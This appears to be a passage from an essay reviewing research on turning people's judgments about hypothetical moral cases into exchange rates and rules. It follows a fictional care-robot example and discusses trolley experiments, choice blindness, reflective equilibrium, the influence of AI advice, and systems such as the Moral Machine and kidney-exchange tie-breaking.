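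Others keep transitivity and reject one of the steps. They hold that at some grade, perhaps where pain first makes it impossible to think about anything else, no shortening of the pain would make up for the extra intensity. With 20,000 grades instead of twenty, this view has the same problem as the fine-grained robot series, where no single step seemed to matter. Vagueness or parity might explain why nobody can find the grade where the trade-off stops.

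The remaining option is to distrust the judgments. Nobody can imagine a headache that lasts 2.3 billion years, and people whose answers barely respond to the number of lakes may also treat a billion years much like a thousand. In that case the torture is better, and the intuition about the two ends is mistaken. This seems the most plausible response to the version with twenty grades. A version with only four steps would start at 162 years, which is easier to imagine, but each step would make the pain much worse, so it would less clearly be an improvement.

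Researchers who accept transitivity still have reason to avoid long chains of exchange rates, because errors multiply along with the rates. If each of nineteen rates is 10 per cent too high, their product is about six times the correct value. It is safer to ask people to compare the two ends of the chain directly and check whether their answer matches the product.

### Real mice

The comparisons so far have all been between hypothetical cases, but *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared a hypothetical choice with one that appeared to be real. Students at Ghent University entered a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. No mouse received a shock. A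 separate group of students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

Of the 192 students in the laboratory, 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of the 83 who only read about it. This difference is unlikely to be chance, and it agrees with an earlier experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people were more willing to harm others for money in reality than in a hypothetical version. Bostyn and colleagues think the students who pressed the button acted out of genuine concern for the greater good. The earlier experiment suggests another possibility, that people describe themselves as more reluctant to cause harm than they are.

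Students who made the laboratory choice said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 per cent sure no shock would come, although only 12 were completely certain. Such doubt reduces the expected harm to one mouse and to five mice in the same proportion, so it should not affect someone who cares only about the ratio. But it could make the button easier to press for someone with a rule against causing harm. Readers of hypothetical cases have doubts too. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, found that people were less inclined to sacrifice one person when the story said that an outcome "will" happen than when it gave the chance as 100 per cent. Stated and real choices can therefore differ because people's beliefs about what will happen differ, even if their values are the same.

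### Do hypothetical answers predict what a person will do?

A group's average answer can change between hypothetical and real cases while its members keep the same order, so Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether individuals' answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted their choices about the mice. Each student rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in ten standard dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point in a student's average rating went with 2.14 times the odds of pressing the hypothetical button and 1.35 times the odds of pressing the real one, but the second figure was not significantly different from 1, which would mean no association. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour, although the ratings did predict how much doubt and discomfort students felt about the real choice.

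Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. Showing a difference requires an interaction term, like the d in the robot formula. When they added one, they estimated that the hypothetical effect was 1.62 times the real one, with a range of about 0.6 to 4.1 based on the standard error. The study had only a 46 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction.

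Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded in a reply that the experiment could not settle whether the two effects differ, but maintained that it gave good evidence of no link between the dilemmas and the real choice. Their published statistics don't support so firm a conclusion, because they imply a range for the real effect of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 found for the hypothetical mice.

Later experiments did find a link between hypothetical answers and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and a larger team had 794 people decide whether two volunteers would receive a real electric shock, painful but safe, or a third would receive it instead. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted these choices "moderately", according to the article, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

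Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that people's first choice did not predict their second. This is compatible with two-thirds of them repeating it, because if about 80 per cent of people chose the more popular option each time, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent would switch even if the two choices were unrelated. The numbers of people at risk were the same in both rounds, but some of them had already suffered, so an exchange rate based on numbers alone could not have predicted the change.

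### A real series with varied numbers

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used something closer to a graded series. He gave 301 people 15 scenarios in which a trolley would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses unless the person deciding diverted it to a side track, where it might destroy other bonuses. Each track held zero to five bonuses. Participants knew that one randomly drawn scenario would count for real. Four to five years earlier, they had all answered six hypothetical dilemmas about deaths.

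People who had always chosen the fewest deaths in the hypothetical dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely always to choose the smallest loss in the real ones four years later. That is impressive after such a long gap, but the figure includes scenarios in which one track was empty and no sacrifice was needed. When there were bonuses on both tracks, so that a sacrifice was needed, the difference was only 7 points and the evidence for it was weak. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were less likely to choose the fewest deaths every time in the hypothetical dilemmas but more likely to choose the smallest loss every time in the real ones, which suggests that the two tasks don't measure quite the same thing.

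People were also more willing to sacrifice the smaller number when the losses were bonuses. With bonuses on both tracks, about 87 per cent always destroyed the smaller number, even if that meant destroying three to save five. In Harry's story, only about half of participants would kill one person to save two. Because Dickinson changed the kind of harm as well as making it real, the experiment can't show which change mattered more. He also classified people by whether they always chose the smallest loss and did not estimate their switching points, so we don't know whether someone who demands a high ratio in a hypothetical series also demands one in a real series.

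### Money and health

Economists have compared stated and real values for longer. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that measured both hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, and in some studies it was much higher. If people overstate everything by the same factor, the relative value of two goods stays the same. A person who really values a forest at $20 and a lake at $10 might say $27 and $13.50, and the forest would still be worth two lakes. But if they overstated only the forest's value, the ratio would be wrong too.

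In 2018, Matthew Quaife and colleagues reviewed how well models based on hypothetical pairwise comparisons predicted whether people would take up a real health product or service. The models correctly identified 88 per cent of those who took it up but only 34 per cent of those who did not. If 50 out of 100 patients would accept a treatment, such models would correctly predict 44 of those acceptances but also wrongly predict that 33 of the other patients would accept. A clinic relying on them would prepare for 77 patients instead of 50. Few studies qualified for the review, so these percentages are rough.

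Hypothetical answers predict some other choices better. Evans and Brandt cite a meta-analysis of 82 studies in which a hypothetical measure of altruism reliably predicted behaviour when people had to choose between their own interests and a group's. They also cite a study of a treatment programme that rewarded patients with vouchers, in which hypothetical choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones predicted how patients redeemed them. However, no single correction would work for all hypothetical answers, because people seem to overstate their willingness to pay and to accept treatments but understate their willingness to harm one mouse to spare five.

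### Which transfers researchers have tested

General patterns often carry over from one setting to another. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* cites an experiment by Natalie Gold and colleagues in which people made the same distinctions between dilemmas when the harm was a lost job or damaged property instead of death. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, civilians and military cadets faced similar choices in a simulation of a remotely piloted aircraft, and both groups tended to sacrifice one to save five. But their reactions also depended on how closely they identified with the setting or the victims. It is riskier to assume that a judgment carries over to a different kind of sacrifice. Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, disagree about the value of trolley dilemmas but agree that someone's willingness to push a stranger off a bridge does little to predict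 whether they would give up their own income or life.

The evidence on real choices covers average behaviour and, less strongly, which people are more likely to make a sacrifice. None of the moral experiments compares a person's switching point in a hypothetical series with the same person's switching point when the consequences are real. Anyone who programs the care robot to send an alert at 8 per cent assumes that the two points match, and that the figure still holds if the message changes or the user has refused consent.

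A hypothetical question is closer to the real decision for the robot's user than it was for the students with the mice, because the user sets the rule in advance and the robot then acts on it. Bialek and colleagues (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas partly because people often have to judge decisions that others make, and the user is in a similar position. But the user will also have to live with the result, and may think differently about an alert at 8 per cent after a false alarm has brought the family over at midnight.

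## When an answer changes, is it an error or a change of mind?

Suppose Clara switches at 8 per cent when she answers the care-robot series on Monday. On Wednesday a false alarm brings her family over at midnight, and on Friday she switches at 20 per cent. The robot could follow Monday's answer, Friday's answer, an average of the two (12.6 per cent on a logarithmic scale) or neither. Keswani and colleagues, whose kidney study found many such changes, argue that the choice depends on why the answers differ. If both answers are noisy reports of the same view, the average is the best estimate. If Clara now minds intrusions more, the robot should follow Friday's answer, and the average is a setting she has never wanted. If she was just exhausted on Friday, Monday's answer is the better guide. If she has no settled view yet, the robot should ask again before relying on either answer.

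Some methods for training AI systems give recent choices more weight, and others reduce the effect of random errors. An engineer needs to know why a choice changed in order to pick the right method, but Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices seldom shows the reason.

The risk level at which an answer changes offers a clue to whether it is an error or a change of mind. The earlier user had a switching point of 8 per cent and a moderate amount of noise. By chance, this user asks for silence 34 per cent of the time at a 10 per cent risk and 6 per cent of the time at a 20 per cent risk. If the switching point had moved to 20 per cent, those figures would be 89 and 50 per cent. A request for silence at a 10 per cent risk is 2.6 times as likely if the switching point has moved as if it has not, and at a 20 per cent risk it is about 8 times as likely. But this only separates a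 shift from random error, and a shift can come from fatigue or pressure as well as from a change of mind.

### Four tests of a genuine change

The simplest test is to show Clara both answers and ask which one she endorses. If she misread a question on Friday, she will probably say so. The researcher can also ask why her answer changed. A reason such as "I hadn't realised how much a false alarm would frighten my daughter" suggests that Clara has learnt something. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, list ignorance, confusion and bias among the sources of error in moral judgment. If a change removes one of these, there is good reason to follow the new answer.

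Another test is whether the new answer lasts, since a considered view should still be there a month later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong relied on this when they questioned people about dilemmas a third time. The last test is whether Clara would have changed her answer if she had been rested and under no pressure. This is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe the answer she would have given. Researchers can only put randomly chosen people under pressure and compare them with the rest.

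A genuine change of mind can fail some of these tests. People sometimes change their minds permanently without being able to say why, and sometimes they change their minds again later. Clara's midnight alarm is also hard to classify, because she learned what an intrusion is like and lost a night's sleep.

### Reasons for an opinion nobody held

The tests can also disagree. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The participants then read some of their answers aloud and explained them. By then, a slip of paper had come off the page and exposed reversed versions of two statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to want to permit it. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal,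 and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Participants missed almost a third of the reversals even on statements they had rated 1 or 9.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) later tested whether the new opinions last. In the first experiment, 140 people rated political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their ratings to the other side of the scale's midpoint. Half of the participants only confirmed their ratings, while the others also explained them. Participants corrected only half of the false ratings. A week later, attitudes were still shifted in both groups, but considerably more among those who had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people found the same.

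These participants gave reasons for the new view and held it for a week, so it passes two of the tests. It fails another because they would not have changed their view without the trick. They saw only the false answer, so showing them both might have exposed the error. The experiment also points to a risk in collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, a remedy that Keswani and colleagues favour. If Clara pressed the wrong key on Friday, asking her to explain her answer could make her believe it.

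### Choices that break an accepted principle

When an answer conflicts with a principle that the person accepts, either could be the mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied such conflicts with 110 people, mostly students, and six principles for choosing between money lotteries. One principle is that someone who picks an option out of three should still pick it if one of the others is removed. Participants first decided whether they wanted each principle to choose for them. They then made their own choices, including many in which people are known to break the principles. For example, someone might pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but switch to the $6 lottery when the $7 one is removed.

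Participants then saw each conflict and could change their choices, drop the principle or leave both unchanged. To see how readily people accept any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each principle. About 85 per cent of participants accepted a typical principle, and about 10 per cent accepted its reverse.

| Rule that the choices broke | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
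|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six principles | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| The reverse of a principle | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The conflicts that participants left unresolved are harder to interpret, because some participants may just have been tired. In a version that charged people a dollar to choose for themselves, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

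The main result is less general than it looks. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that people were reliably more willing to revise their choices for a principle than for its reverse in only two of the six cases, the principle about disappearing options and transitivity. They then tested the first of these on 451 new participants online. On average, people who had broken the principle brought 21 per cent of their conflicts into line with it, compared with 7 per cent for the reverse. But 78 per cent of participants had accepted the principle and 51 per cent had accepted its reverse, so at least 29 per cent had accepted both, even though the two contradict each other. Many of them were probably not reading closely.

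Choices that violate another of the principles, independence, may not be mistakes. Under this principle, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third lottery. Bayle and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept breaking this principle after reading the argument for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of both kinds involve some "education" or "preaching", so participants who do revise their choices may be deferring to the teacher.

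Reconsideration made people's choices more consistent with the simpler principles. We don't know whether it also made those choices more stable, because nobody asked the participants the same questions again on a later day.

### Two meetings about health priorities

Discussion exposes people to arguments they might not think of alone. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, brought together 60 patients from two general practices in York, in ten groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, for about two hours each time. Near the start of the first meeting and at the end of the second, each participant filled in a questionnaire on whether 21 characteristics, such as smoking or old age, should raise or lower a patient's priority for treatment.

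At first, about half of the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. After the discussions, many no longer did. Across all 21 characteristics, 105 answers moved to "the same priority" and 17 moved away from it. If people had been wavering around settled views, about as many answers would have moved each way, so their views shifted in one direction.

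It is less clear that their views became more consistent. On a separate question about people who are largely responsible for their own illness, 18 of the 60 participants changed their answers, some in each direction, and the number who wanted to give such patients lower priority rose slightly, from 17 to 21. The participants had therefore become more lenient towards smokers but not towards people who cause their own illness. These views are consistent only if the discussions had persuaded them that smokers are less to blame than they had thought.

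Dolan and colleagues suggest that people became reluctant to make clear-cut decisions because they saw how complicated the choices were. But people may also have answered "the same priority" because it was the least awkward answer after four hours in a group that may have included smokers. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, and no third questionnaire to check whether the new views lasted.

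Deliberation can also change what people will accept without changing what they prefer. *Solidarity and cost management* cites American research in which people who had deliberated about health spending became more willing to abide by a group's decision, even if they had chosen differently themselves. That willingness may be all a hospital needs from its patients, but a researcher who wants to know Clara's own switching point has to measure her view separately from her willingness to go along with others.

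### Revising cases and principles together

The lottery experiment let people give up either a choice or a principle, and many philosophers think moral reasoning should work the same way. Nelson Goodman described the method for the rules of logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he called its end point reflective equilibrium. A person starts with calm, confident judgments about cases and looks for principles that would explain them. Any judgment or principle can be revised, and when two conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, continuing until everything fits. In the "wide" version of the method, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

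Suppose that Clara wants an ordinary alert from 8 per cent and live video only from 50 per cent, and believes that video is three times as bad an intrusion as an alert. She also accepts the formula p × I = B. Her views conflict, because a breach three times as bad should have a switching point three times as high, which is 24 per cent. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of the three:

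| What Clara keeps | What she revises | Badness of the injury, in ordinary alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from 8%, video from 50% | Video is 6.25 times as bad as an alert | 12.5 |
| Alert from 8%, video three times as bad | Video from 24% | 12.5 |
| Video from 50%, video three times as bad | Alert from 16.7% | 6 |

Each row is consistent, but the last makes the injury only about half as bad as the others do. If Clara tends to keep whatever she settled first, the order of the questions will determine her final answers. This illustrates, on a small scale, a standard objection to reflective equilibrium, that people who start with different views may each reach a consistent set and still disagree. The philosopher Richard Brandt added that making prejudices fit together doesn't make them credible. The danger is real, since the order of dilemmas affected which principles professional philosophers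 endorsed, and buyers in the anchoring experiments gave prices that were orderly relative to each other but depended on an arbitrary first number.

Defenders reply that wide reflection should weaken the influence of a bad starting point, because it makes people consider alternatives they would not have chosen. They can also accept that some disagreement will remain. That is tolerable for care robots, since Clara and Doug can each have their own settings, but a hospital needs one policy for allocating kidneys. For Clara's robot, it matters whether she would reach the same setting from different starting points. A researcher could start some users with the alert and others with the video, then see whether the two groups' settings converge as they reflect. None of the reconsideration experiments above did this.

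### Advice from an AI system

An AI system could help Clara reflect, but it could also choose her starting point. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested a mild form of influence by telling people what they supposedly cared about. In their first study, 91 participants made a graded series of ten choices between two kidney patients. One patient would live for 20 years and had no dependants, while the other had four dependants and would live for between 1 and 19 years, depending on the case. Participants then read a randomly assigned message that an AI model had found they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependants. When they judged the same ten cases again, their answers showed no detectable shift.

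In two further studies, the message came before any kidney choices and told participants that they cared more about one feature than the other. The last study also attributed some of the messages to a test by "expert psychologists". The table shows how often participants chose the patient who would live longer.

| Message | Second study (322 people) | Third study (369 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
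| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependants | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependants | not tested | 42% |

Only the psychologists' message about life expectancy had a clear effect. The 56 per cent in the second study was of borderline significance even when tested for a shift in one direction only. The 5-point difference for the same AI message in the third study is no larger than the difference between the two groups that received no message. So this is weak evidence that the AI label changed anyone's answers, but fairly good evidence that invented feedback can change them if people trust its source. The messages contained no information about the patients, so any change they caused did not make people's answers better informed.

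Chan and colleagues suggest that participants in the first study formed a rule during their first ten choices, which would have kept the message from swaying them. If so, a user should answer the whole series before receiving any advice. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also differed in their wording and cases.

Direct advice about a dilemma can have a clearer effect. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave people advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet most said they would have judged the same way without it. What people say about their own judgments is therefore poor evidence that a change was free of outside influence.

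*People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) reports that people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones even when both gave identical advice. This preference fits the stronger effect of the psychologists' label, but people can still be influenced by an adviser they say they distrust.

The direction of an assistant's influence may also be hard to control. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations about conflicts between values, with three language models as assistants. Without steering, all three leaned towards personal freedom over security, a conflict close to the one between Clara's privacy and her safety. When the researchers steered the assistant towards one value and the user towards the other, the side that matched the assistant's original lean often prevailed. Steering that worked in the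 early turns often faded or reversed later. The "users" were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show how far an assistant would move a person. If people do follow assistants, one with this lean would tend to raise Clara's switching point.

### Answers that the system has shaped

Suppose that Clara's own switching point is 8 per cent and the robot suggests 20. If she moves three-tenths of the way towards the suggestion, as people do with an anchor, she answers

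0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 20 = 11.6 per cent.

The robot adopts 11.6 per cent as its next suggestion. If Clara's underlying view is still 8 per cent, she answers 9.1, then 8.3, and the error shrinks towards zero. But if she has come to believe her own answer, as Strandberg and colleagues' participants did, her view is now 11.6 per cent. The robot's suggestion matches it, so she gives the same answer every time. She will endorse that answer and can probably give reasons for it. Her response stability is perfect, although her answer comes partly from the robot's first guess.

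More answers would not expose the problem, because the same suggestion has affected all of them. Statisticians can work out how much evidence such answers contain. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of r, then n answers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers are worth 1.8. Even this is too generous if every suggestion pushes Clara the same way, which makes the error a systematic bias. A system that counts the ten answers as independent will become confident in a setting that it helped to produce.

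The designer can limit the damage by keeping a record of the answers Clara gave before any suggestion, and by leaving suggestions out of some later questions at random. Varying the suggestions between users would show how much they shift a group's answers. But a suggestion can also move people by giving them a good reason, such as a fact about falls that they didn't know. The gap between answers given with and without suggestions measures the influence, but someone still has to judge whether it was the kind Clara would want.

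## How have such answers been used to set the goals of automated systems?

Clara's robot is fictional, but researchers have built prototypes that turn people's judgments about hypothetical cases into rules for cars, kidney exchanges and medical robots. There is no sign that any of the best-known prototypes has gone into regular use. AI companies, whose systems many people rely on, mostly write down the trade-offs those systems should make instead of measuring how people would make them.

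### Whom should a car spare?

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. The cases varied the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2018, after the site had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People mostly spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, so in a direct choice between the two, people spared the young about three times in four.

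That figure describes how much visitors agreed, but it isn't an exchange rate. Finding one would require cases that set one child against two elderly people, then three, and so on. The Moral Machine did vary group size, giving one side one to four more people than the other, but most of its features were simple contrasts such as male or female.

The site combined features at random, which lets a statistician separate their average effects. This makes for a weak complaint when Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, say that random combinations make it hard to see how each feature influenced people. Their better objection is that people may have spared children because children can't jump out of the way, or because they have lived less of their lives. These reasons lead to different rules for a frail 80-year-old.

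Gros and colleagues asked 100 people, all under 35, to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant attributes such as physical harm and delay were to a series of traffic scenarios. Participants rated the relevance of four attributes, including physical harm and the legality of the car's action, differently in life-or-death situations than in everyday driving. The researchers eventually want to combine attributes like these in a weighted sum. But they can't get the weights from these ratings, because a person who rates physical harm 4 and delay 2 has not said how many minutes of delay they would accept for a slightly lower risk of injury.

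In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned the Moral Machine's data into a decision procedure. They fitted a weighted sum of features to the choices of each of about 1.3 million visitors, then averaged everyone's weights into one model. A car facing a new dilemma would use the average weights to score its options and choose the one with the highest score. They aimed to reach the result that a vote among all those people would give, without holding the vote.

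Each visitor had made only about 14 choices, too few to determine one person's weights on more than 20 features. Averaging weights can also give a different result from counting votes, because people who answer more consistently tend to have larger weights and so count for more. Suppose that one voter gives sparing pedestrians over passengers a weight of 3, and two others give it −1. The average is about 0.33, so the car spares the pedestrians, although two of the three voters would have spared the passengers. Such reversals seem to have been uncommon, since the average model agreed with a vote of the individual models more than nine times in ten in the researchers' tests.

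Noothigattu and colleagues presented their system as a proof of concept. By then, a German government commission on automated driving had rejected one of the public's clearest preferences. Its 2017 guidelines forbid cars from choosing between potential victims based on age, sex or physical condition.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. Rachel Freedman and colleagues used public opinion to break these ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

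They first asked people which facts about patients should count. From the answers they chose age, drinking and health, and gave each two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight kinds of patient. Next, 289 people chose between pairs of them, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to give each kind a score s, where

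P(A over B) = sA / (sA + sB).

This is the earlier version of the model with s = e^v. Finally, the algorithm found every set of swaps with the maximum number of transplants and picked the set whose patients had the highest total score.

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored about 0.24, and a 70-year-old with the worse level of all three features scored about 0.003. People would choose the first patient over the 70-year-old 99.7 per cent of the time, according to the formula. This doesn't mean the first patient's life is worth more than 300 times as much, because nearly everyone might make the same choice even if the difference seemed small to them.

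Adding up the scores still treats them as amounts of value. Suppose one set of swaps would save the first patient and the last, for a total of 1.003, and another would save two 30-year-olds with cancer in remission, for a total of 0.48. The algorithm would choose the first set by a wide margin, even though the researchers had only asked people to compare one patient with another.

Such a mistake can do only limited damage, because the designers decided in advance to put the number of transplants first, so the scores never reduce the total. The survey used only two ages, 30 and 70, so it also can't show where between them people's priorities change. The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated exchanges. Some of the researchers later worked on the repeated kidney studies, in which people reversed about one in five of their hard choices.

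### From verdicts to a readable rule

Awad, Anderson and colleagues proposed a more general procedure in 2020. Researchers write short stories in which values conflict, the public gives verdicts on them, and a learning program extracts a principle that people can read and a machine can follow. Two of the team, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, had been developing programs of this kind since the mid-2000s. In that earlier work, they rated how far each possible action fulfilled or violated each duty, from −2 to 2, and the program searched for a rule that fitted the verdicts.

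One program used a few medical cases with agreed answers to derive a rule for patients who refuse treatment. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and would either cause any harm or forgo a great benefit. The Andersons also used a principle of this type in a small humanoid robot that reminded people to take their medicine and decided when to notify someone, but only as a demonstration.

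The five-point scale makes this a coarse graded method. Anyone can check its thresholds, but they depend heavily on how a designer scores real situations. If the designer codes a 5 per cent chance of serious injury as −1 and a 10 per cent chance as −2, a rule that mentions "severe harm" will put the robot's switching point between 5 and 10 per cent without the public having any say in it.

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues let participants decide when a system could make each recommendation. Their example was Aerial, an app that estimates whether a patient with chronic lung disease is about to have a flare-up and recommends what to do. A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has the disease chose the three factors that mattered most to them: shortness of breath, lifestyle and whether the patient follows the prescribed therapy.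 They then placed coloured poker chips on a five-point scale for each factor to show where the app could recommend care at home, medication or contacting a professional that day.

They then considered the factors together. In an earlier pilot, participants had decided that moderate pain normally calls for medication, but calls for a doctor if the patient isn't following the therapy at all. The later group adopted a simpler rule, under which the app gives the most cautious advice that any factor calls for. A good score on one scale can therefore never make up for a bad score on another, so the group's answers show the scores at which the advice changes but give no exchange rate between the factors.

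The group also refused to let a shortage of staff affect the advice, although pressure on the health service was one of the three values the researchers had brought to the workshop. An app that followed these answers would send the same number of patients to the doctor even when surgeries were full. A group that included a hospital manager might have decided differently. Ziegfeld and colleagues were testing the workshop method and present its results only as illustrations.

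### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has the more ambitious goal of combining a person's scattered preferences into one utility function that an AI could pursue. People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but a question can bring up others. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he defines a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as an email or a friend's question, that leads a person to picture a situation and judge, aloud or silently, that one version of it is better than another. A one-step hypothetical raises an issue that is new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

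Armstrong writes the judgment as a function J of two situations. The sign of J shows which one the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. Swapping the situations reverses the sign. J has no value for most pairs because the person has never compared them. He later defined these partial preferences as contrasts along a single dimension with everything else held constant, which is also how neighbouring cases in a graded series differ.

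The questions are short so that they change the person as little as possible. Armstrong also wants each to be the first one the person is asked in a given period, perhaps a week. This would rule out a normal graded series, where earlier cases can influence later ones. No one could ask a person so many questions at that pace, so the AI would have to estimate how the person would react to each.

A reaction to a hypothetical case can express one preference or combine several. Suppose that a cathedral is on fire and ten firefighters could save a relic, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them will die. "No object is worth a life" is a simple preference. Someone else might decide against the rescue after considering the relic's history, the believers who treasure it, the expected loss of one life and the fact that firefighters accept danger. Armstrong regards this second answer as composite,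 a collection of preferences connected by a chain of reasoning, and doesn't think it should count as a single preference. Clara's verdict at 8 per cent is probably composite too. It may combine her fear of lying injured, her wish not to worry her daughter and her dislike of being watched, and a graded series of cases shows only the balance between them.

He expects the answers to contradict each other depending on wording and timing, more often than answers to familiar questions do, but thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. Combining the answers is difficult because the outcome depends on the mix of questions unless something else fixes the weights. Suppose that J favours an alert by 2 when a question mentions broken bones and favours silence by 1 when it mentions surveillance. If the AI considers one question of each kind, the average favours an alert by 0.5. If it considers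 three questions about surveillance for each one about bones, the average favours silence by 0.25.

For part of this job, Armstrong uses preferences about preferences, such as Clara's wish not to let fear decide for her. These preferences come from the same kind of questioning, so they may conflict too. He aims for an adequate synthesis rather than an elegant one, and includes starting rules that these preferences can modify only in specified ways. One critic asked how an AI could extend a preference such as "happy experiences are good" to every possible world when nobody knows which physical systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. His proposal is a research plan, and he has published worked examples but no system that carries it out.

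### Generated cases and interviews

Language models have made cases much easier to write. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step procedure. Researchers collect real questions people might ask an AI system, then hold workshops where experts name the dimensions that matter. A language model produces new cases by varying those dimensions, and members of the public judge and improve the results. The finished collection can serve as precedents, much as earlier rulings do for a court. For the care robot, the dimensions might be the chance of injury, the content of the message and whether the user has refused in writing. Varying all three would help reveal interactions that a single series misses, if the experts thought of the right dimensions.

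A language model can also generate the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a model generated open questions or borderline cases on topics such as when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, then used each person's answers to predict their verdicts on new cases. Its predictions were often better than those based on instructions that people had written themselves. Like active learning, this method adapts to each answer, but the model also selects the opening case and the wording for every user, so any bias in those choices would affect all of them.

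Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use interviews to collect reasons instead of exchange rates. A chatbot presents a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and asks the participant what an AI should pay attention to when it answers. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices in the participant's own life. It then writes a "values card", which lists what the person attends to for its own sake. One such item is whether the AI can help the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective.

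Participants next compare two cards for the same situation and say which is wiser. A value counts as wiser if someone who has learnt to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because it captures what really mattered about the other or balances it against another concern. Each judgment becomes an arrow from one card to another, and the arrows form a "moral graph". An AI that receives a similar request would look for the cards at the top of the graph.

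Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent considered the final graph fair, even if others had judged a different value wiser than their own. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women as experts. Klingefjord and colleagues consider this an advantage over case-based methods that require choosing experts beforehand.

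The approval figures show that people liked the process. They are weaker evidence that the cards record what people valued before the interview, because a chatbot wrote the text that participants endorsed. In the Swedish park experiment, many people defended the reverse of opinions they had just expressed.

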